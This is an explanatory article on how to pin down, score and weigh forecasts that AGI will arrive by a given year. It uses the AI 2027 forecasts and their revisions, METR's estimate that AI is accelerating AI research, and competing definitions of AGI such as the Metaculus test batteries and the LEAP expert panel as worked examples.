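# Forecasts that AGI will arrive by a given year: how to score them, and how much an early record should count

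## What a forecast of AGI by a given year is, and who has made one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters differ on how much "nearly all" covers and which people set the standard. A forecast of AGI by a given year specifies such a milestone and a date, and a careful forecaster also gives a probability. For example, a forecast published on the blog Astral Codex Ten defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and puts the chance of it by 2027 at 25%.

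The best-known date is 2027, in large part because of *AI 2027* (2025). In this scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, a fictional company hands its AI research over to AI during that year and soon has machines far more capable than people. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. His group, the AI Futures Project, now forecasts several milestones that are defined more precisely than the term AGI alone. An Automated Coder (AC) is good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work, which is what the group means by AGI.

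### A date is a spread of probability

Someone who says "AGI in 2027" rarely believes in that year and no other. Behind the year there is usually a date distribution, which spreads probability over all the possible arrival years. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster holds this one:

| Arrival | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034–2040 | Later or never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
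| Chance in the period | 18% | 14% | 11% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| Chance by its end | 18% | 32% | 43% | 52% | 59% | 65% | 70% | 84% | |

The modal date is the single most likely year, here 2027. The median date is the point by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival, and the running total passes 50% only in the autumn of 2030. Both are honest summaries of the same belief, and they lie more than three years apart, because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but can arrive very much later. The same forecaster also thinks it 82% likely that AGI will not come in 2027. (Forecasters seldom quote the average date, since any weight on "never" leaves nothing to average.)

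The median also moves later as years pass without AGI. Suppose 2027 ends without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else. The 18% for that year drops out, and the new median is the date by which half of the remaining 82 points, or 41, have accumulated. Counting from 2028, that happens at the end of 2031. The median is now more than a year later, although the forecaster has not changed any opinion about the years still ahead.

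Real forecasts show the same gap. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's modal year was 2027 and his median was 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. His co-authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and one of them, Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, suggested reading the story as a scenario at roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Later accounts left out much of this. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the Washington Post compared Kokotajlo's old modal year with a newer median, which exaggerates any delay in his forecast.

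At the end of 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, published his forecast for human-level AGI as a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail to the right, with its mode in 2025 and its mean in 2028. The median of such a curve lies between the mode and the mean, so Legg put more than half of his probability after 2025. The fact that AGI didn't arrive by the end of 2025 therefore counts only a little against him.

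### What makes a forecast checkable

Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether a forecast came true, together with the person or body that applies them. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge converses in writing with a machine and with people and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil and Kapor wrote rules for the judges, the interviews and what would count as a pass, so the bet can be settled even if people disagree about whether the test is a good sign of general intelligence.

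The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, publishes predictions and grades them a year later. One entry in its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The list gives neither a threshold nor a probability. Another entry predicts that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led model research on equal time and compute while setting its own agenda. Because this entry specifies the opponent and the terms of the contest, two graders who disagreed about AGI could still agree on whether it came true. Even fairly concrete wording leaves room for interpretation. The 2025 edition predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American-dominated frontier "on a major leaderboard", and the graders marked it correct because the Chinese model Kimi K3 led one ranking, for web development.

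Some forecasts are also conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow development, a missed date would not refute the forecast, because its condition would not have been met.

A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Nobody can measure calibration on AGI itself, because it arrives once or not at all, so any evidence has to come from a forecaster's other questions. The State of AI Report has graded 69 predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. This is an unusually open track record, meaning a list of past forecasts with their outcomes,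 but it cannot show calibration because the predictions were made without probabilities. A 48% hit rate would be consistent with good calibration if each prediction had been given a 50% chance, but would show very poor calibration if each had been given 90%.

Correct predictions do not all deserve the same credit. One that the report counts as correct was that challengers would fail to make a meaningful dent in Nvidia's market position. Anyone following the rule "things stay as they are" would have predicted the same. Such a rule is a baseline, a simple method that a skilled forecaster ought to beat. In AI, the harder baseline to beat is usually "the trend continues". In August 2025, Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Models had reached 94% by September 2026,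 as Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Most of the difficulty was in choosing which trend to continue. Todd explains that he often placed his forecasts halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since, and progress stayed on the faster one.

### Who has forecast what

Very different kinds of forecaster have named dates for AGI, including the heads of the large AI companies. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that by April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Their wording varied a good deal, as Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI, which doesn't commit him to a year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably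 three to five years off. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two or three years. Anthropic itself went further and forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, a date now only weeks or months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction, criticised it as imprecise, and put its chance of coming true at about 6%.

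In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Readers could take that phrase to mean a probability of 20% or 60%.

Two large groups have forecast later dates. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and asked when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. On Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts, the community's date for AGI at the start of 2025 was July 2031.

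Sceptics make forecasts too, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes ones that others can check. At the end of 2025, he wrote that "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)". He gave no probability, but he reported that, by his own count, sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 had proved correct.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest forecast in the table, from November 2026. It is by Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, and its range reflects differences among them.

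| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | Year | Stated probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2002 | Computer passes the Turing test | By 2029 | None |
| Shane Legg | 2011 | Human-level AGI | 2025 (mode), 2028 (mean) | Full distribution |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | 50% (10% by 2027) |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AGI | 2027 | "Strikingly plausible" |
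| Metaculus community | January 2025 | AGI | July 2031 | 50% |
| Demis Hassabis | Early 2025 | AGI | 2028–2030 | "Probably" |
| Dario Amodei | Early 2025 | "Country of geniuses" | 2027–2028 | "Quite likely" |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | AGI | 2027 (mode) | 50% by 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| Marcus | End of 2025 | No AGI | Through 2027 | None |
| State of AI Report | 2026 | AGI | 2027 | None |
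| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | Before 2028 | 35–65%, if nobody slows AI down |

The table shows who said what, but readers can't use it to rank the forecasters, because seven of its eleven rows have no number in the last column and hardly any two rows describe the same event.

Kurzweil repeated his 2029 forecast in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. In a 2023 interview, Legg gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, close to his forecast twelve years earlier. According to Wiblin, the Metaculus date slipped to November 2033 during 2025, and he thought the change fairly reflected the industry's mood at the time.

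That mood has since reversed. Lifland and colleagues, who like others had moved their dates later during 2025, now think an SAR is likely to arrive in 2027. Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot retrace the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but still gives an SAR in 2027 somewhat less than an even chance. He also reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argued in 2025 that AGI was not around the corner, now expects superintelligence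 by 2030.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

Any claim that AGI has arrived has to start from what AI can already do, which is a lot in some kinds of work and surprisingly little in others. The best models often complete software tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours, and METR has struggled to devise tasks long enough to find their limit, as Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. On a set of well-specified office tasks from 44 professions, AI graders preferred the human expert's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. AI also does some of the work of building AI. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured model research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, but people still set the tasks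 and supervised, and *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) finds no demonstration yet of sustained self-improvement without people. Models still do badly at long, messy work. In July, on a test built from month-long office projects, Fable 5 completed everything a task required only about 3% of the time. An AI managing a real café in Stockholm found it an electricity supplier and hired two baristas, but then ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them and ran the bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Newer models have come out since July, and Wiblin notes that nobody has a good measure of whether the gap in performance between tidy and messy work is closing.

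### Three questions about any such forecast

Because AI's abilities are so uneven, whether a forecast came true may depend more on the milestone it named than on what the AI can do. By the end of 2027, a model might be able to run a laboratory's research but still lose money running a café, and Aschenbrenner, Marcus and the *State of AI Report* could each claim to have been right about that year.

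The forecaster who gave an 18% chance for 2027 will be neither right nor wrong when that year ends, but the forecast can still be scored. If AGI has arrived, that forecaster deserves more credit than someone who gave it 2% and less than someone who gave it 60%. If it hasn't, the order reverses. A forecast that says only "AGI 2027" can't be scored this way because it states no probability.

Most readers care about what they can infer from the result about the forecaster's next forecast. Many people have named many different years, so someone was bound to be close. If AGI arrives in 2027, a person who predicted that in 2024 may have understood what drives AI progress or may have been lucky. Readers will have to decide which before they trust the same person about 2028.

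## Establishing exactly what was predicted

Headlines and memory often get a forecast's year, milestone or even author wrong. A reader who wants to score one has to go back to the original words and write down six things:

1. The earliest dated text, as it stood on that date, with later additions marked.
2. The milestone, in the forecaster's own definition.
3. Whether the text is a forecast or a scenario. A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail, and its author may think that exact course unlikely.
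4. The probability, and the kind of date it goes with: a mode, a median, or "by the end of" some year.
5. Any condition, such as "no deliberate slowdown".
6. Every later revision, with its date.

It is best to do this before the outcome is known, because most of these entries leave some room for judgement, and people who know the outcome tend to read it into the text.

### What *AI 2027* forecast

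Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025 and have since changed its web page. In November 2025 they added a note distinguishing the year they had thought most likely from their median forecasts, which were later. The note repeated what Alexander had written on Astral Codex Ten at the launch, so it was not a retreat, though it can look like one.

According to a history that the AI Futures Project compiled in January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 since December 2022, and it was still 2027 when the team began its first draft of *AI 2027* in January 2024. He moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, but the story still used 2027, which remained the single year he thought most likely. In episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, his co-author Eli Lifland explains that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of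 work. So the dates in the story partly reflect what Kokotajlo believed in early 2024.

Even that history mixes milestones. The entry for November 2020 is about a "point of no return", and the one for November 2023 is about AI that could automate 99% of remote jobs. The entry for 2018, a median of 2070, is a guess based on a 30% chance by 2040.

Lifland says the team tried to give its real view on the big questions, such as timing, and then added details it knew were improbable. He put the AIs' specific goals in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. Choosing the most likely event at every step would have produced a bad scenario, because too little would happen. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance of at least one such event in 24 months is 1 − 0.97^24, or 52%. The scenario also has two endings, a race and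 a slowdown, which can't both come true. Readers can fairly hold the team to the timing and to the numerical forecasts published beside the story, but not to every plot detail.

The mode and the median together narrow down the probability. Kokotajlo's median fell in 2028, so he gave at most a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. The total by the end of 2028 was at least 50%. Because 2027 was his modal year, 2028 cannot have contributed more than 2027 did, and so at least half of that 50% fell before 2028. His probability for arrival by the end of 2027 was therefore between 25% and 50%. That is far from a confident prediction of 2027, but he didn't think the date far-fetched either. (At the time he was speaking of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. The group's history counts this as his AGI date.)

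The condition is harder to fill in. The authors did not agree until August 2026 on whether they were forecasting the actual world or one in which nobody slows AI down. Their supplementary materials implied the actual world, but some authors had been assuming the other, so the entry for April 2025 should be "unclear".

### How 2027 became "2034"

On 31 December 2025 the group published a new model of AI timelines. Newspapers soon reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast, and several gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task. Compared with the 2027 in the scenario's title, that looks like a seven-year delay.

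A correction that the AI Futures Project published on 27 January 2026 shows that the comparison mixes different statistics, people and milestones. The 2027 date was a mode, while the new dates came from running the model once with every input set to its median, which doesn't generally give the median of the model's results. The inputs were Lifland's, because the model's website displayed his by default, and his dates are later than Kokotajlo's. The 2034 date was for superintelligence, which comes after AGI.

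A like-for-like comparison gives a smaller change. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to December 2030. The group counts "2028" as the middle of that year, so the delay was about two and a half years. Lifland's median went from 2031 to January 2035, a delay of three and a half years. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but they greatly overstated the change in Kokotajlo's.

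The model's output also differed from its makers' forecasts, so Lifland's own numbers are the ones to score. His median for an Automated Coder (AC) was about a year and a half later than the model gave with his inputs. For Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), his forecast was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

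### The revisions of April and August 2026

The dates moved earlier again in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts for AC more than a year earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Their main evidence was METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a set success rate. They now thought it was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also changed what he thought AC would require. He had thought it would take AI that succeeds 80% of the time on three-year tasks, but reduced this to one-year tasks after seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

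By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were less happy with time horizons, since nobody knows what length of task corresponds to AC. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other methods, one based on company revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version of the uplift method uses three of Kokotajlo's estimates. He put uplift at 2, thought that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and guessed that AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. His overall forecast, which drew on a fuller model, was six months earlier.

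| Date of text | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
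| November 2026 | SAR | In 2027 | In 2027 |

It matters which milestone a date refers to. Someone who took Kokotajlo's "November 2027" from August as his date for AGI would have misread his forecast by at least a year. He didn't expect even a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a less demanding milestone than TED-AI, until around the end of 2028.

### Turning two dates into a distribution

Two dates with probabilities are enough to reconstruct a forecaster's rough distribution if the reader assumes its shape. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave AC a 50% chance of arriving by November 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030, which are 15 and 44 months from mid-August 2026.

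A common choice for waiting times is the log-normal curve, the shape Legg used, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The centre of the bell is at ln 15. On a bell curve the 90% point is 1.28 standard deviations above the centre, so one standard deviation here is ln(44/15) / 1.28, or 0.84. The chance of arrival within *t* months is then the share of a bell curve lying below ln(*t*/15) / 0.84 standard deviations. The end of 2027 is 16.5 months away, which works out at 0.11 standard deviations above the centre, or 55%. The other years follow in the same way:

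| AC arrives | Rest of 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance in the period | 8% | 47% | 23% | 10% | 5% | 7% |
| Chance by its end | 8% | 55% | 78% | 88% | 93% | |

Kokotajlo gave a third date, a 10% chance by January 2027. The calculation didn't use it, so it can serve as a check. The curve reaches 10% after 5.1 months, in the middle of January 2027, so the assumed shape fits his forecast very well.

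A log-normal curve doesn't fit Lifland's forecast. He gave 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070, which are 41 and 530 months away. A curve through those two points reaches 10% in November 2026, but his 10% date was June 2027. His forecast has a much longer tail than the curve allows, perhaps because he thinks the whole approach has a real chance of stalling. Nobody could have noticed the mismatch if he had given only the 50% and 90% dates.

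### The revision of 10 November 2026

The latest revision followed METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They relied mainly on Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

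The figure depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that handling the benchmarks differently gives values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation.

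METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues combined that guess with the estimate that progress was running at 1.9 times the old rate, and concluded that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer, since 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, which makes the rate 1.72 times the old one.

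This surprised them. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs. The speed-up also put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario, although Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had measured overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later raised to 75%.

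When something happens that a model gave a 4% chance, the model may be wrong, the measurement may be wrong, or an unlikely event may have occurred. The forecasters mostly concluded that their model was wrong, though they called their analysis of why "highly preliminary". All of them now expect an SAR in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

They used several methods to reach these numbers. Their main model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, gave an SAR median of February 2027. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. These methods rely heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

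The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, which may prove wrong. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Amodei asked the industry in September to slow its work on capabilities, and Lifland and colleagues themselves want a pause.

### The dispute over METR's estimate

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought the evidence was strong. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is met if the pace of progress has roughly doubled, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that the company had probably already crossed it. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

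The blogger Karthik Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings in an explainer but later changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the report contains no evidence about the step from SAR to TED-AI. People who forecast later dates often accept that AI will automate AI research. They doubt that this will quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything else, since other fields may need data that is slow to collect.

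He also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not the compute that researchers use for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend speeds up progress 1.24-fold with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute, so experimental compute has very likely risen above its trend to some extent.

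Tadepalli then considers staff's reports of their own productivity. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff said that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. He calculates that even a 7-fold speed-up would mean Anthropic should fire 98% of its researchers rather than give up frontier AI, a conclusion he thinks few of those researchers would accept. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of their team's compute, to keep frontier AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies they work about 1.3 times faster, and that overall progress is only 1.10 to 1.12 times faster. Finally, he points out that Google DeepMind has caught up in public models without showing an acceleration like Anthropic's, which is odd if help from AI now determines which company leads.

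Lifland and colleagues published before Tadepalli did, but their post answers part of this. The straight-line extrapolation assumes no further acceleration from AI and still reaches an SAR by the end of 2027. Whether AI or experimental compute produced the recent pace matters little for that method, as long as the pace continues. It might not continue if Anthropic can't keep increasing its compute so quickly. The OpenAI survey is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a different company and compares the newest models with GPT-5.2, which leaves out whatever help researchers got from GPT-5.2 itself. Tadepalli agrees that the true effect was probably larger than 1.12, though not by much.

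Mowshowitz expects an SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI because it could be used to build better AI. That assumption is disputed, and METR's data don't test it, so the SAR forecast has considerably more evidence behind it than the 35–65% for TED-AI.

### Claims without a number

The AI Futures Project gives numbers, but it is harder to tell what Aschenbrenner's essays from June 2024 predicted. He called it "strikingly plausible" that AGI would arrive by 2027, and also that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by then, which they could do without being AGI. Elsewhere he wrote that "we are on course for AGI by 2027", which sounds like more than an even chance, but he also warned that the error bars were large. "By 2027" could also mean either before 2027 begins or before it ends.

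Anthropic's forecast has a better milestone. In March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected powerful AI to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027". It described systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use any interface available to a person doing digital work, and can work on their own for hours, days or weeks. But the probability is unclear. Redwood Research observed that "we expect" suggests more than 50%, while some of the company's other statements sound weaker. Redwood thought events would clearly refute the forecast by the middle of 2027, but warned that outsiders might have to wait longer to find out if a company kept its best models to itself.

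People disagree widely about what verbal expressions of probability mean. *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), by the senior CIA analyst Sherman Kent, describes a 1951 estimate in which his office called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but learned that a State Department official had read the phrase as much lower. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

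In a later experiment, described in Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports put numbers on sentences that differed only in the words for probability. They broadly agreed on "better than even" but disagreed widely about most of the other phrases. Definitions don't fully solve this problem. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) found that people's readings of sentences from United Nations climate reports differed from the official meanings even when they had the definitions in front of them.

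The best remedy is to ask the forecaster for a number while the outcome is still unknown. If that isn't possible, a scorer should write down a range, such as 20% to 60% for "strikingly plausible", and check whether the verdict is the same at both ends.

### One entry for each version

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 at the start of 2025, 2028 that spring, the end of 2029 by August, and December 2030 the following January. In April 2026 it moved earlier, to about the middle of 2029. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes. But if AGI arrives in any year from 2027 to 2030, whether Kokotajlo seems to have named the right year will depend on which version an admirer or critic chooses to cite.

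The remedy is to record each version separately, with its date, and score them all. Suppose TED-AI arrives in November 2027. The April 2025 version earns credit for giving a probability between 25% and 50% two and a half years ahead. The January 2026 version, with its median in December 2030, scores worse than its author's reputation would suggest. The November 2026 version gets credit for its 35–65%, but it came only a year ahead, after METR had published its report, so it is fairest to compare it with other forecasts from the same month. If 2027 ends without TED-AI and nobody has slowed development, the January 2026 version scores best of the three.

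Updating a forecast doesn't add a separate test, because versions written a few months apart share most of their reasoning and a single event settles all of them. Five successful updates on the date of AGI are much weaker evidence of skill than five successful forecasts about different things.

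## Deciding what would count as AGI arriving

In September 2026, two executives announced that AGI was here. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, then posted that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on AGI, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. When a reporter asked Brockman whether his statement was a formal announcement, he replied that AGI had become more of a spiritual concept, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026).

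A forecast of AGI by 2027 is incomplete unless somebody decides before the date what would count as AGI arriving. People have tried to settle this with tests, job descriptions, votes, a named judge, a company's preferences, a contract, a composite score and bets.

### Batteries of tests

Metaculus has two long-running questions about the date of AGI, and each defines AGI as a single system that can pass four tests. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) has the easier set of tests. The system must pass a Turing test at the level of the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest. It must score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to only by using common sense. It must score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from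 images of the pages. Finally, it must explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

The tests for "general AI" are harder. The prediction market Manifold copied their wording in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask the machine. It must also be able to control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions. It must average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer.

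The general AI question resolves when the first of three things happens: someone demonstrates a system that meets all four criteria, a system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it could, or a committee decides by majority vote. The committee would consist of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. Developers' statements could settle the question even though they have an obvious interest in the answer. Brockman's remarks don't qualify, because he mentioned none of the tests.

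Both Metaculus questions were still open in autumn 2026, with median dates of 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. A year before, the medians had been 17 October 2027 and June 2033, so the weak date had moved only six weeks earlier and the general date more than two and a half years earlier. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the weak date was already 2028 in October 2022.

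The weak date hardly moved over those four years even though AI improved enormously, most likely because somebody has to run the tests. The Loebner Prize was last held in 2019, and AI companies gain little by proving that their newest models can tell what a pronoun refers to. Forecasters on this question are partly predicting when someone will run the tests and how strictly Metaculus's staff will interpret the rules.

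The model car test causes a different problem, because most forecasters use "AGI" for an AI that can do cognitive work. An AI that could do every office job in the world but couldn't direct a robot's hands would still fail the general AI tests.

### Jobs, and a vote about them

Another approach is to define AGI by the work it could do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform, or what share of the work counts as "most".

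The Forecasting Research Institute added numerical thresholds to the definition of AGI for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, its report on a survey from April and May 2026, defines AGI as a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation" on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. If an accountant costs $60 an hour, the AI may use up to $300 of computing to do an hour's worth of her work.

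Each of these choices can move the date. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes a scale by Legg and others at Google DeepMind on which an AI counts as "competent AGI" if it matches the median skilled person and "expert AGI" if it matches the 90th percentile. An AI might reach one level years before the other. LEAP compares the AI with people's performance in 2025, so workers who later improve with AI's help don't raise the standard. The word "every" makes the definition very strict, since a system that beat professionals in all occupations but one would not meet it.

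The institute has also worded the definition in two ways. A footnote to the same article describes an AI that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. An AI better than 95% of lawyers and worse than the best ones could meet the main definition but not the one in the footnote.

Nobody can test an AI in every occupation, so LEAP leaves the decision to its own panel. It asked members how likely it is that more than half of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

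It is easy to forget the "if" and report that experts expect AGI by 2050. Multiplying the two answers gives only a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%), 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall median is therefore in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same people.)

A panel can use common sense where a written test would have a loophole. But the panel may not agree until well after AI has the ability, its membership will change over the decades, and voters may use their own definitions instead of the survey's. Forecasts of votes can also be misread. An earlier LEAP question asked what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios for 2030, and the institute at first presented the answers as probabilities. But someone certain that 30% of the panel would choose a scenario and someone who thought 30% was only the most likely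 share would both have answered "30%". The AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the probability of a majority.

Differences in definition explain only part of the gap between LEAP's experts and the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters think TED-AI could well arrive before 2028. LEAP's standard is lower in that the AI has to beat the 90th percentile rather than the top experts. But it also requires the AI to be on sale, affordable and good enough in every occupation, and a majority has to agree. Those extra conditions could easily add a few years to a forecast, but hardly twenty.

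### One named judge

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used a single judge. Its forecasters gave the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar gives the median answers:

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
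| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only five AI experts answered, so the 9% could have been quite different if one or two of them had thought otherwise. (How accurate the tournament's forecasters were on other questions is a separate matter.)

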